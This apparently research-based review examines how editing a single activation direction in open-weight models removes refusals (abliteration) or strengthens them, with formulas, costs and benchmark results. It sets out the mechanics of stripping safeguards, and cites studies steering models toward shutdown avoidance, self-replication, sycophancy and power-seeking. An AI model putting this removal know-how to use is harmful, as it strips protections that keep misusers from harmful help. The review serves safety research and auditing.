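# The dual-use symmetry of representation-level edits and the safety of open-weight models

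## What is a representation-level edit, and why can it serve both attack and repair?

A representation-level edit changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It requires no new instructions in the prompt and no further training. Much of the research on these edits concerns how chat models refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that deleting one direction from a model's activations suppresses refusal. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) then proposed "the opposite approach", a closely related edit that makes a model refuse more. The resemblance suggests a symmetry in which the same access lets people either weaken or strengthen a safeguard.

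The question matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and, with suitable hardware, run and edit. The developer cannot recall the copies. A company that offers a chatbot over the internet keeps the weights on its own servers, so its customers cannot access the activations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safe and describes research on safety tools designed for them as limited.

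The examples below involve two people who have each downloaded a copy of a model. The misuser's copy has working safeguards, which he wants to remove. The deployer wants to offer her model to others but has found a problem with it. It may refuse too few harmful requests, or it may have been damaged by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. Training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can cause bad behaviour far outside that subject, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Both people can read and change every number in the model. The misuser only needs the model to answer him, while the deployer needs it to refuse the right requests and still answer the rest.

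### Refusal as a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current models, each token has a vector called the residual stream, typically thousands of numbers long, that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions, one from an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of everything that earlier parts of the model have added to it, which makes it possible to convert an edit to the activations into an edit to the weights.

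Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Refusal training teaches a behaviour but does not reliably remove the knowledge that a harmful answer would draw on, so Abu Shairah and colleagues call it only a partial safeguard. The model's harmful abilities therefore remain even when a deployer strengthens refusal, and a misuser can expose them by switching refusal off. Unlearning is a separate task that uses training or editing meant to remove specific knowledge from a finished model.

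The idea that a behaviour as complicated as refusal can correspond to a direction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the working assumption that models represent many concepts as approximately straight lines in activation space. A direction is a unit vector v that tracks a concept or behaviour. The dot product v·h, which multiplies matching entries of v and the activation h and adds the results, gives the component of h along v. A larger component means a stronger expression of the concept. The hypothesis has known exceptions, such as the days of the week, which models can arrange in a circle (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*).

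The usual way to estimate a direction is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on one set of prompts that brings out the behaviour and on a contrasting set that does not, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts:

r = (average h on the first set) − (average h on the contrasting set),  v = r / |r|

For refusal, the two sets are harmful and harmless requests. These requests differ in more than whether the model refuses them, so the subtraction doesn't guarantee that v represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger, or something with no simple name. They also chose it from many candidates because removing it suppressed refusal and adding it induced refusal. Their result therefore shows that directions with both effects exist in the 13 models they studied, but not that every direction whose removal suppresses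 refusal will also induce refusal when added.

A single direction may not capture the whole refusal mechanism. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) uses one vector as a proxy for refusal and finds that, in most models, it predicts how other steering vectors affect safety. But removing the other vectors' overlap with it did not fully undo their side effects, which is consistent with refusal occupying several dimensions.

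### Three operations on a direction

Given v, there are three simple things to do to an activation h. Removal, or directional ablation, subtracts the component along v:

h' = h − v(v·h)

Scaling multiplies the component by a chosen factor and leaves everything else in h alone:

h' = h + a·v(v·h)

A positive a amplifies the behaviour, a value between −1 and 0 weakens it, and a = −1 is removal. The remaining operation adds a fixed offset, the same for every input:

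h' = h + c·v

Activation steering means adding, scaling or removing a direction in a model's activations during inference. A runtime patch is a safeguard that works this way and is not part of the original weights.

A toy model with two dimensions instead of thousands shows the differences. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Suppose a harmful request produces h = (5, 5), a harmless one produces (2, 1), and the model refuses whenever the component along v exceeds 4. The model refuses the harmful request, whose component is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and answers the harmless one, whose component is 2.

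| Operation | Harmful request, starting at (5, 5) | Harmless request, starting at (2, 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | component 7 | component 2 | refuses only the harmful request |
| Removal | (0.8, −0.6), component 0 | (0.8, −0.6), component 0 | answers both |
| Scaling up by half | (7.1, 7.8), component 10.5 | (2.6, 1.8), component 3 | refuses only the harmful request |
| Fixed offset, c = 5 | (8, 9), component 12 | (5, 5), component 7 | refuses both |

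Scaling widens the gap between the two requests from 5 to 7.5. The offset keeps the gap at 5 but pushes both requests over the threshold, moving the harmless request to exactly where the harmful one began. Arditi and colleagues observed this effect in a real model, which refused to list the health benefits of yoga when they added the refusal direction on harmless instructions.

Removal sets every input's component to zero, and in this example it sends two different inputs to the same point. The symmetry first fails here, because the edit can no longer be undone. If a misuser had only halved the components, to 3.5 and 1, a deployer could double them and recover the original values exactly. After full removal, doubling leaves both at zero. Adding a fixed offset of 7 would return the harmful request to (5, 5), but it would move the harmless request there too, so it would not restore the difference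 between them. *COSMIC* (2025), a study of how to find refusal directions, likewise describes directional ablation as removing all the information encoded in the direction.

The toy example exaggerates how much the edit removes. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, harmful and harmless requests will usually differ along other directions too, so the model loses only the part of the difference that lay along v.

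Zero is also not a neutral value. In the example, the harmless request started at 2, so removal moved it too, to a level where neither request had been. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this is normal, because typical activations lie far from the origin and the usual level of a behaviour is rarely "none". Their alternative first sets the component to its average on prompts without the behaviour (2 in the example), then adds as much of the direction as the operator wants. In one of their models, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, plain removal produced gibberish, while the corrected edit kept the text coherent. Removing a direction therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will be absent, though in practice it often is.

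### Building an edit into the weights

An edit that needs extra code at every step is inconvenient to distribute, and anyone who runs the model can leave the code out. An embedded edit instead builds the operation into the weights, so it needs no extra code at inference.

Let x be the residual stream before some layer writes to it, z the internal signal that the layer is about to write, and W the matrix that turns z into a contribution. After the write, the stream is x + Wz. Apply removal to this sum, writing vᵀ for v laid out as a row:

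(x + Wz) − v vᵀ(x + Wz) = [x − v(vᵀx)] + [W − v(vᵀW)]z

If every earlier contribution has already lost its component along v, then vᵀx = 0 and the first bracket is just x. What remains is x + W'z, with

W' = W − v(vᵀW)

The edited matrix therefore has the same effect as the runtime operation. The argument for this starts at the token embeddings, where the stream begins, and proceeds layer by layer. It requires the same change in every part of the model that writes to the stream, because a single unedited part could write the direction back in. Arditi and colleagues prove the equivalence under this condition, so their runtime results carry over to the edited weights. Abliteration is directional ablation of refusal written permanently into the weights.

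Scaling embeds in the same way:

W' = W + a·v(vᵀW)

A mirror edit has the same form as abliteration but is used to strengthen a safeguard or suppress misaligned behaviour. To suppress a misaligned behaviour, the deployer removes the direction for that behaviour instead of the refusal direction. Removing a component twice gives the same result as removing it once, so removal has the same effect whether it acts on the whole stream or on each contribution. Scaling compounds, so multiplying a component by 1.5 twice multiplies it by 2.25. The embedded version of scaling therefore differs from a runtime rule, because it scales each contribution once, as it enters the stream, while the runtime rule rescales the entire stream after every layer.

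A fixed offset cannot be added to a weight matrix in this way, because no change ΔW gives ΔW·z = c·v for every z. Matrix multiplication is linear, so doubling z doubles ΔW·z, and z = 0 gives zero, but the offset has to stay the same. It therefore needs a separate bias term. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) treats steering vectors as biases, adding one trained vector at the end of each layer and leaving the original weights unchanged. An offset can therefore be distributed with a model as an extra parameter, although a recipient can set that parameter to zero and recover the original model.

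By the weight formulas, if the deployer amplifies refusal and the misuser removes it along the same v, removal cancels the amplification whichever edit comes first. If amplification comes first, the subtraction deletes the whole component along v, including the amplified part, and leaves the same weights that removal alone would have produced. If removal comes first, vᵀW' = 0, so the amplification term a·v(vᵀW') is zero and the deployer's edit changes nothing. A mirror edit can still have an effect after removal if it writes a new component along v instead of scaling what is left, as the rule of Abu Shairah and colleagues does, but a later removal would delete that component too. In practice, a deployer who still has access to the original release can go back to it.

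All this assumes that a layer's output enters the stream unchanged. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, points out that some model families first rescale each entry of the output by a separate factor. Suppose an edited layer outputs (0.8, −0.6), whose component along v is zero. If the next step multiplies the entries by 1 and 2, the stream receives (0.8, −1.2), whose component along v is −0.48, so the edit no longer keeps the layer from writing along v. Four of the eight larger models in Young's comparison rescale outputs this way, and the rescaling would affect a mirror edit in the same way as an attack.

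Beyond these special cases, changing activations and changing weights are related but distinct. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to activations and to weights can match to a first approximation. They differ because a layer's output is added to a copy of its input that bypassed the layer. Updating the layer's weights leaves that copy unchanged, whereas editing the sum changes both the output and the copy. Removal is an exception because applying it everywhere also cleans the copy.

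### Who is steering

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, January 2026) distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of builders and users to reliably get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to elicit behaviour the builders disallow. Safety requires high authorised steerability, because an operator must be able to make a model stop or refuse, while security requires low unauthorised steerability. With open weights the two are hard to separate, because the misuser has the same means of control as the deployer. Hoscilowicz hypothesises that the gap between the two kinds of steerability remains small.

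Hoscilowicz's own experiment used prompts rather than edits. It ran several versions of the open-weight model Qwen3 through 76 scenarios designed to draw out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or self-replication, each time with a short suffix that either encouraged or forbade it. For the 30-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions, an automatic judge found the behaviour in 81.69% of responses with the encouraging suffix and 2.82% with the forbidding one. For the version without instruction training, the rates were 60.00% and 25.35%, a much smaller gap. This fits the dilemma, because the training that makes a model responsive to its operator seems to make it responsive to everyone. But a suffix leaves the model unaltered and lasts for one conversation, and Hoscilowicz leaves edits to activations for future work. The experiment supports the idea that one model can move far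 in both directions, but not that abliteration and a mirror edit are equally strong or that either one lasts.

### Three claims inside the symmetry

"The same edit works both ways" can mean at least three things, and they could easily have different answers.

The first claim, that attack and repair use the same mathematics, is largely true. As Glass and colleagues note, a single strength parameter covers full removal, partial suppression and amplification. But full removal has no inverse, and it overrides scaling along the same direction, as shown above. The scaling formula also implies that amplification cannot create a behaviour that has no component to amplify, and that it has no natural stopping point, whereas removal ends at zero. In preliminary tests with a direction for short answers, Glass and colleagues found that uniform doubling produced degenerate text.

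The second claim is that the two edits require similar resources. Arditi and colleagues estimate that abliterating a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing, and Young says abliteration generally requires a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single graphics processor. For the mirror edit, Abu Shairah and colleagues estimated their direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, also without fine-tuning. The edits themselves do seem to require similarly few resources, but a deployer must also check that the model still answers ordinary questions and has not become worse at something else. A misuser can skip most of that checking.

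Needing few resources for an edit is also only a limited advantage to a misuser. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) points out that an adversary with this much access already has more direct routes, such as fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues argue on similar grounds that their method does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. The argument seems right for misusers who know how to fine-tune, but it is weaker for those who do not.

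The algebra does little to settle the remaining claim, that the edits are equally effective and equally durable. Measuring effectiveness means counting responses. The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a judge counts as answered. Repairs also require a count of the harmless requests that the model wrongly declines. Researchers have often measured one use and only asserted that the other works. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* reports that removing rejection-related directions made a model comply with more harmful requests. It notes that one could add those directions instead, but does not test this.

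There is reason to expect these edits to work differently for attack and repair. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered one 8-billion-parameter model toward 50 behaviours by adding a direction for each. Misaligned behaviours such as sycophancy and power-seeking were among the easiest to amplify. Across the behaviours, the model showed more of the target trait as the edit grew stronger, then less, while the quality of its text declined throughout. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100, against about 88 with ordinary prompting. Bas and Novak did not test how easily the same directions suppress misalignment, so the finding applies only to misuse. They also cite earlier work by Miehling and colleagues, who found that models are often easier to steer one way than the other along the same dimension.

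A misuser's edit only has to last on a private copy, where nobody is trying to undo it. A deployer who releases a repaired model needs the repair to survive ordinary fine-tuning and deliberate attack on copies that other people control. Tamper resistance is a safeguard's ability to withstand deliberate changes to the weights or activations. A mirror edit has none against someone who finds the same direction and removes it.

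## How well does deleting a direction remove a model's refusals?

Deleting the refusal direction from a downloaded model usually makes the model refuse less, but the size of the effect varies widely. Early results looked more uniform. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates and produced unsafe answers, which suggests that a model needs the direction to refuse. The models normally answered a separate set of 100 harmless instructions, but adding the direction made them refuse, which suggests that the direction is enough to cause a refusal.

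Arditi and colleagues also built the edit into the weights of six models and measured attack success on 159 harmful requests. The three Qwen models answered 78% to 84% of them, compared with less than 10% before the edit. The three Llama 2 models answered only 4% to 23% with their system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, but 61% to 80% without it. Removing the system prompt changed the Qwen rates by less than ten points. The Llama 2 system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, although further analysis suggested that its wording alone did not explain the difference. An edited model can therefore still refuse if its system prompt encourages refusal. This offers little protection against misuse, because someone running their own copy can leave the system prompt out.

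### Newer releases are not uniformly harder to strip

By 2026, the developer of a rival removal method had reported that deleting a direction worked well on older models but was often "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. If that were generally true, open-weight models would be getting safer against this attack with each release. In November 2026, Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer release from the same developer's line.

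He edited every model with several methods. Three estimate one or more refusal directions and remove them, and he added a fourth of this kind on the smallest pair. The competing method adjusts the weights, without estimating a direction, until the model's internal outputs on harmful prompts resemble its outputs on harmless ones, while keeping the harmless ones fixed. It can therefore also change parts of refusal that lie outside any single direction. Every method had the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how far the edited model's first token could differ from the original's on harmless prompts.

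Young then gave each edited model 972 held-out harmful prompts and used a separate model, WildGuard, to classify whether each response was a refusal. The search had not used WildGuard, so no method could do well just by being optimized against it. The table gives the newer release's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer release refused more often.

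| Older and newer release | Unedited | After direction-based removal (average) | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

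Newer releases kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors after direction-based removal, and between 26 points less and 34 points more after the optimisation-based method. The effect on the gap between releases also varied by pair. The newer Mistral model began with a lead of almost 18 points over its predecessor, and both kinds of removal eliminated that lead. The two OLMo models began almost level, but the newer one kept far more refusal after direction-based removal.

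Whether a model appears to resist editing can depend on the method used. The newer Gemma model still refused 90.1% of the prompts after the plain difference-in-means edit, about the same as before the edit, but only 0.6% after the optimisation-based edit. An auditor who tried only the plain edit would have called this model highly resistant. The optimisation-based edit was less effective on the newer of the two large Qwen models, where it left 40.4% refusal, compared with 14.0% for the best direction-based edit.

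The result depends, too, on how long the attacker searches and how much change to the model he will accept. Young also tested eight published models that other people had edited to remove refusals, and four of them refused less than his own best version of the same model. In two cases, the refusal rates were 1.4% compared with his 14.0%, and 0.7% compared with his 10.8%, with almost no difference in average benchmark scores. His figures are therefore upper limits on how often a model would refuse a more determined misuser.

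Chance in the search also affects the results. When Young repeated the ten searches on the smallest pair with a different random seed, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14.2-point increase after optimisation-based removal fell to zero. He ran each search on the larger models only once. After he allowed for this variation in two ways, the OLMo increase under direction-based removal was the only difference between releases that stood out under both.

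The choice of test prompts can also change the sign of a result. The Gemma increase of 4.7 points after direction-based removal came entirely from 200 malicious-code requests that Young compiled himself. The newer release's refusal rate was 49.3 points higher than the older one's on those requests, but 6.8 points lower on the 772 prompts from public test sets. He therefore concludes that resistance depends on the release pair, the method and the budget, and that an auditor can infer little from a newer release date alone. He recommends that audits use at least one method of each kind, repeated searches, prompts from more than one source and at least two judges.

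The two releases in each pair also differ in size, architecture and training, so the comparison cannot show why one pair behaves differently from another. Young tested one possible cause, the rescaling of layer outputs that lets part of a deleted direction back into the residual stream. Correcting one of the direction-based methods for this rescaling lowered refusal by 3 to 20 points on all four affected models. With the corrected method, the newer OLMo model still refused 57 points more than the older one, so the rescaling explains little of the OLMo result. The correction also came with a 21-point drop in the newer Gemma model's average benchmark score.

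### What counts as a refusal

All these percentages depend on how researchers identify refusals. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues combined a phrase list with a classifier for harmful content, because a phrase list cannot show whether an answer is coherent or harmful.

Young expected phrase counts to miss many refusals, and compared them with WildGuard's labels on the same responses. Over the first 100 tokens, the two measures' average refusal rates across his 42 edited models were within half a point of each other, but their rates for a single model typically differed by 7 points, in either direction. Over the full responses, phrase counts gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because edited models often answered and then added a disclaimer.

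Editing a model also makes phrase counts less reliable. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa between phrase counts and WildGuard was 0.73 on the unedited models and 0.40 on the larger edited ones. Kappa between WildGuard and a second language-model judge was 0.82 on the edited models, though two judges can make the same mistakes. Young had no human labels for these responses, so he cannot establish which measure is right. Earlier work he cites compared such measures with human labels and found a kappa of 0.37 for keyword matching and 0.61 for WildGuard.

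A low refusal rate can also overstate the success of an attack. Among the responses from the larger edited models that WildGuard did not classify as refusals, another classifier found harmful content in only 75.1%. Because refusal rate and attack success rate differ, a comparison between an attack and a mirror edit has to use the same measure for both.

### One direction or several

If refusal occupied several directions, deleting one could leave the rest in place, which might explain some of the uneven results. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for multiple directions by dividing refusals into 11 types and estimating a direction for each in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some types concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others concerned questions that treat the model as a person, requests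 it has no means to carry out, and requests too incomplete to answer. In the Gemma model, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

Adding any of these directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together as the strength increased, in much the same way. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, and the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. At the strengths in the main results, nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything, so the refusal rates could not differ much. Joad and colleagues found the same joint rise at lower strengths, although it was somewhat more gradual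 for the types unrelated to safety.

The directions differed more when they were deleted. Joad and colleagues took a mixed pool of prompts that the models had originally refused and counted how many refusals disappeared after each deletion. Deleting the direction for one type of refusal removed less than a quarter of the refusals in 27 of 33 cases. Deleting a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 types removed 69.5% to 87.1%, so deleting a single direction can remove most refusals if it captures what the types have in common. The paper also reports that deleting a safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the main safety direction removed only 2% to 14% of refusals in the mixed pool.

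To explain the overlap, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features that many types of refusal share, and a longer list of features specific to a subject or style. On this account, each direction combines the same features in different proportions. Adding any of these directions strengthens the shared core, but deleting one can leave much of the core intact.

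Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions a researcher needs to control refusal reliably. They call a behaviour one-dimensional if a single direction can both induce and suppress it, and further directions add almost nothing. Refusal of harmful requests met this test in both of the small models they studied, and several distinct directions worked about equally well. But under an instruction to refuse everything, including harmless requests, even five directions did not control refusal reliably. Removing them had little effect on refusals in the Llama model, while in the Qwen model it affected refusals but also damaged the text.

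The method may partly explain the contrast. Wang and colleagues estimated the safety directions from harmful and harmless prompts, but the general ones from refusing and agreeing responses. They also removed directions in only part of the network, so later layers could write them back. Still, removing the safety directions did little to suppress general refusal, which is some evidence that the two kinds of refusal differ inside the model.

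Young's review describes further findings that complicate the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues found "concept cones", in which several directions and their mixtures all control refusal. They also showed that intervening on one direction can change the effect of another, even when the two are perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

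These results conflict less than they seem to, because refusal can involve many directions even if deleting one well-chosen direction is enough to suppress most of it. Young's own data are consistent with this, since a refined method that removes only one direction left less refusal than a method that removes several in seven of the ten models. He cautions that his version of the several-direction method may understate how well that approach can work.

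If refusal of harmful requests depends on one direction, a developer knows what to protect, and could prevent an attacker from estimating that direction or train the model to keep refusing without it. If several directions can each support refusal, a defence built around one of them could give false confidence. If the model also has a separate signal for harmfulness, it might still represent a request as harmful while answering it, even after its refusals have been removed. A company that runs the model could in principle monitor that signal, but someone misusing their own copy has no reason to do so.

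The evidence suggests that deleting one direction is often enough for an attacker to remove a model's refusals of harmful requests, even though that direction is not the whole mechanism. A model that withstands a direction-based attack can still be vulnerable to other methods. The newer Gemma and OLMo models kept much of their refusal under most direction-based attacks, but lost nearly all of it to a method that does not involve finding a direction.

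### Complying and being competent

Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge or skill it lacks. The studies behind the figures in Young's review suggest that small models, at least, can comply with far more requests than they carry out successfully.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, tested models with 3 billion parameters or fewer on legitimate defensive-security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and on requests for misuse. Deleting a single refusal direction raised the average score on the legitimate tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it raised the share of misuse requests that the models complied with from 0.10 to 0.47. Fine-tuning on security tasks instead raised the score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13, which suggests that the models' main obstacle had been lack of skill rather than refusal. The misuse figures rest on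 only ten requests, so across three models the increase would be from 3 answers out of 30 to about 14.

Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, separated willingness from ability by testing three sizes of one coding model. They asked each to introduce a specified security flaw into a safe program, with the aim of producing training data for tools that detect such flaws. Before the edit, the 14-billion-parameter version refused every request, while the 3-billion version almost never refused. Deleting several refusal directions brought refusals to zero or close to it at every size. Success rates then depended on the model:

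| Parameters | Refusals before the edit | Successful answers after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | almost none | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5% or 73%, depending on the source of the programs | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

The smallest model did not refuse even before the edit, so its failures afterward reflect a lack of ability. Only refusal had kept the largest model from succeeding about nine times in ten. If this pattern holds for other tasks, the same edit does more harm on a more capable model, because that model can do more once it stops refusing. The study does not show how far the pattern extends, because it covers a single kind of flaw in one programming language and the two larger models performed about equally well.

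Young also cites a study by Nikolić and colleagues in which jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's refusals, reduced accuracy by up to 92%. The researchers had trained models to refuse harmless topics so that they could check the answers. The 92% drop came from the worst jailbreak and is weak evidence of how much deleting a direction harms a model. In Young's own tests, the average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points across the 42 edited models. Someone who edits a model to misuse it therefore usually keeps most of its general ability, though the edit cannot make a weak model competent.

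### Side effects on unrelated decisions

Benchmarks of ability can miss changes in what a model tends to choose. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such changes by having four models predict whether the prices of 60 Warsaw-listed shares would rise or fall in the coming weeks. The models were two originals, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, and a stripped version of each. All four received the same briefings and answered five times per share in each of 18 weeks, making 21,600 decisions in total. Short-term share prices are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between the models would reflect inclination more than skill. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

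The stripped models were more optimistic. They bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in the Gemma pair and 7.4 in the Qwen pair. Fafuła had registered this prediction before collecting the data. Both stripped models also used fewer words of doubt when the task required them to criticise their own decision, although he fixed the list of such words only after the run. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in the Qwen pair but fell very slightly, by 0.008, in the Gemma pair. The same kind of edit can therefore have opposite side effects in different models.

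A loss of ability does not seem to explain the shift, since the stripped Qwen model followed the required format as well as the original did. But Fafuła compared each original only with its stripped version and did not test a control edit along an unrelated direction, so any edit of similar size might cause the same optimism. Both stripped models also came from the same third party, so the effect could depend on how that party carries out the edit.

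Differences between a stripped model and its original can come from conversation formatting or compression as well as from the edit. In an early run, the stripped Gemma model came with an outdated file for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła discarded the run and collected that model's decisions again. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed in different ways, and its main finding did not hold under the cleaner design.

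A little extra optimism about share prices hardly matters to someone who wants answers to harmful requests, but it matters more to someone who downloads an edited model to avoid needless refusals and then relies on its judgement. Such models are easy to get. Young found that other people had already published versions of nine of the ten original models in his comparison with refusal removed. All ten belong to well-known families, so the share could be lower among less popular models.

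## Can the same kind of edit strengthen refusal or change a model's values?

Weight edits can make a model refuse harmful requests more often and can help change how it answers contested political questions. In tests, the refusal edit worked well on plainly worded harmful requests but less well on jailbreaks, and it made some small models refuse harmless requests more often. The political edit was combined with further training, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

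### Writing refusal into the weights

Abu Shairah and colleagues call their mirror edit rank-one safety injection. They estimate a safety direction s by difference in means. Then they change every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W' = W + a·s·wᵀ

Here a sets the strength and w is the average of the rows of W. The added matrix has rank one, so everything it contributes points along a single direction, s.

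The size of the contribution varies with the input. Each row of W produces one entry of the layer's output, so the average row produces the average entry:

W'z = Wz + a·m·s, where m is the average entry of Wz

In the toy example, s = (0.6, 0.8), and we can treat the two requests as a layer's outputs. The harmful request (5, 5) has an average entry of 5, and the harmless one (2, 1) has an average of 1.5. With a = 1, the edit raises their components along s from 7 to 12 and from 2 to 3.5, so the model still refuses only the harmful request. But if an output's average entry is negative, the same edit pushes it away from refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues describe a "small, consistent push" towards safety and justify it for an average input, but the formula does not guarantee that push for every input.

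Abliteration subtracts a layer's own component along s, whereas injection adds an amount that depends on the average entry, so injection does not exactly reverse abliteration. After abliteration, both toy requests sit at (0.8, −0.6), where the average entry is 0.1. Injection then adds the same 0.1 to both and cannot restore the difference between them. Because injection normally destroys no information, anyone who knows s and a can subtract it again, which makes the deployer's injection easier to undo than the attacker's abliteration.

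### More refusals, at a cost

Abu Shairah and colleagues tested nine safety-trained models. They used another model to judge how often each one refused 550 harmful instructions, and they measured compliance with 512 ordinary harmless ones. They also measured how often jailbreak prompts from several collections succeeded. The table shows five of the models, with results from WildJailbreak, the collection whose prompts succeeded most often against them before the edit.

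| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5% → 92.7% | 99.2% → 95.9% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.5% → 99.6% | 99.6% → 98.6% | 93.7% → 61.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% |

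Six of the nine models refused more than 95% of the plain harmful requests before the edit, which left little room for improvement, so the jailbreak results are more informative. Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing on plain requests, but its attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell by 32 points. Five of the nine edited models still answered more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts. These prompts came from existing collections, and an attacker who adapts prompts to the edited model might do better.

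The smallest models lost the most compliance with harmless requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that they still gained more in refusals than they lost in compliance, but that compares percentages of two very different groups of requests. Suppose that 1% of the requests to a deployer's copy of Llama-3.2-1B are harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, the edit would make the model refuse about 13 more harmful ones and about 330 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful answers would be. The compliance test used a random sample of everyday instructions, so it may also understate the loss on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

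Scores on six standard benchmarks of general ability mostly changed by only a point or two. The largest drop was 4.4 points, for Qwen2.5-0.5B on a test of yes-or-no questions.

A more selective edit might do less damage. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, argue that many behaviours depend on a small subset of a model's components, so applying one fixed change everywhere does unnecessary damage. They use a steering vector to work out which components matter, then make a separate rank-one edit to each. On two models with about 7 billion parameters, *Steer2Edit* reports a better trade-off than standard activation steering between refusal under strong jailbreaks and general usefulness. The baseline is steering at runtime, so the result does not show how the method compares with rank-one safety injection.

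### Repairing deliberately uncensored models

Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried to repair four Dolphin models, which their developer had fine-tuned to ignore safety. They expected these models to refuse too little for the usual comparison of harmful and harmless prompts to reveal a safety direction, so they put the same instruction to refuse harmful requests before both sets of prompts. The subtraction cancels what the instruction adds to both sets and keeps the difference in how the model responds to them. They tested the edited models without the instruction.

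Refusals rose from 23.5% to 46.0% in the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, and from 65.8% to 100% in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the other two, refusals rose from 50.0% to 86.0% and from 64.4% to 92.0%. All four still answered at least 99.4% of harmless requests. When the researchers estimated the direction without the instruction, three of the models refused less after the edit than before it. A deployer therefore cannot assume that the standard procedure will find the right direction in a damaged model, and using the wrong direction can reduce refusals further.

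The results suggest that fine-tuning had suppressed these models' ability to refuse without erasing it. After the edit, the 8-billion-parameter model refused every plain harmful request but still answered more than 80% of the prompts in one jailbreak collection. Because the Dolphin models had lost their refusals through fine-tuning rather than abliteration, the experiment does not show that injection can repair an abliterated model.

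Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test whether their edit survives later fine-tuning or deliberate attempts to remove it. They call the change permanent because it is part of the weights, but removing s later would still delete it. They also cite earlier findings that even small fine-tunes done with good intentions can undo refusal.

### Editing political answers

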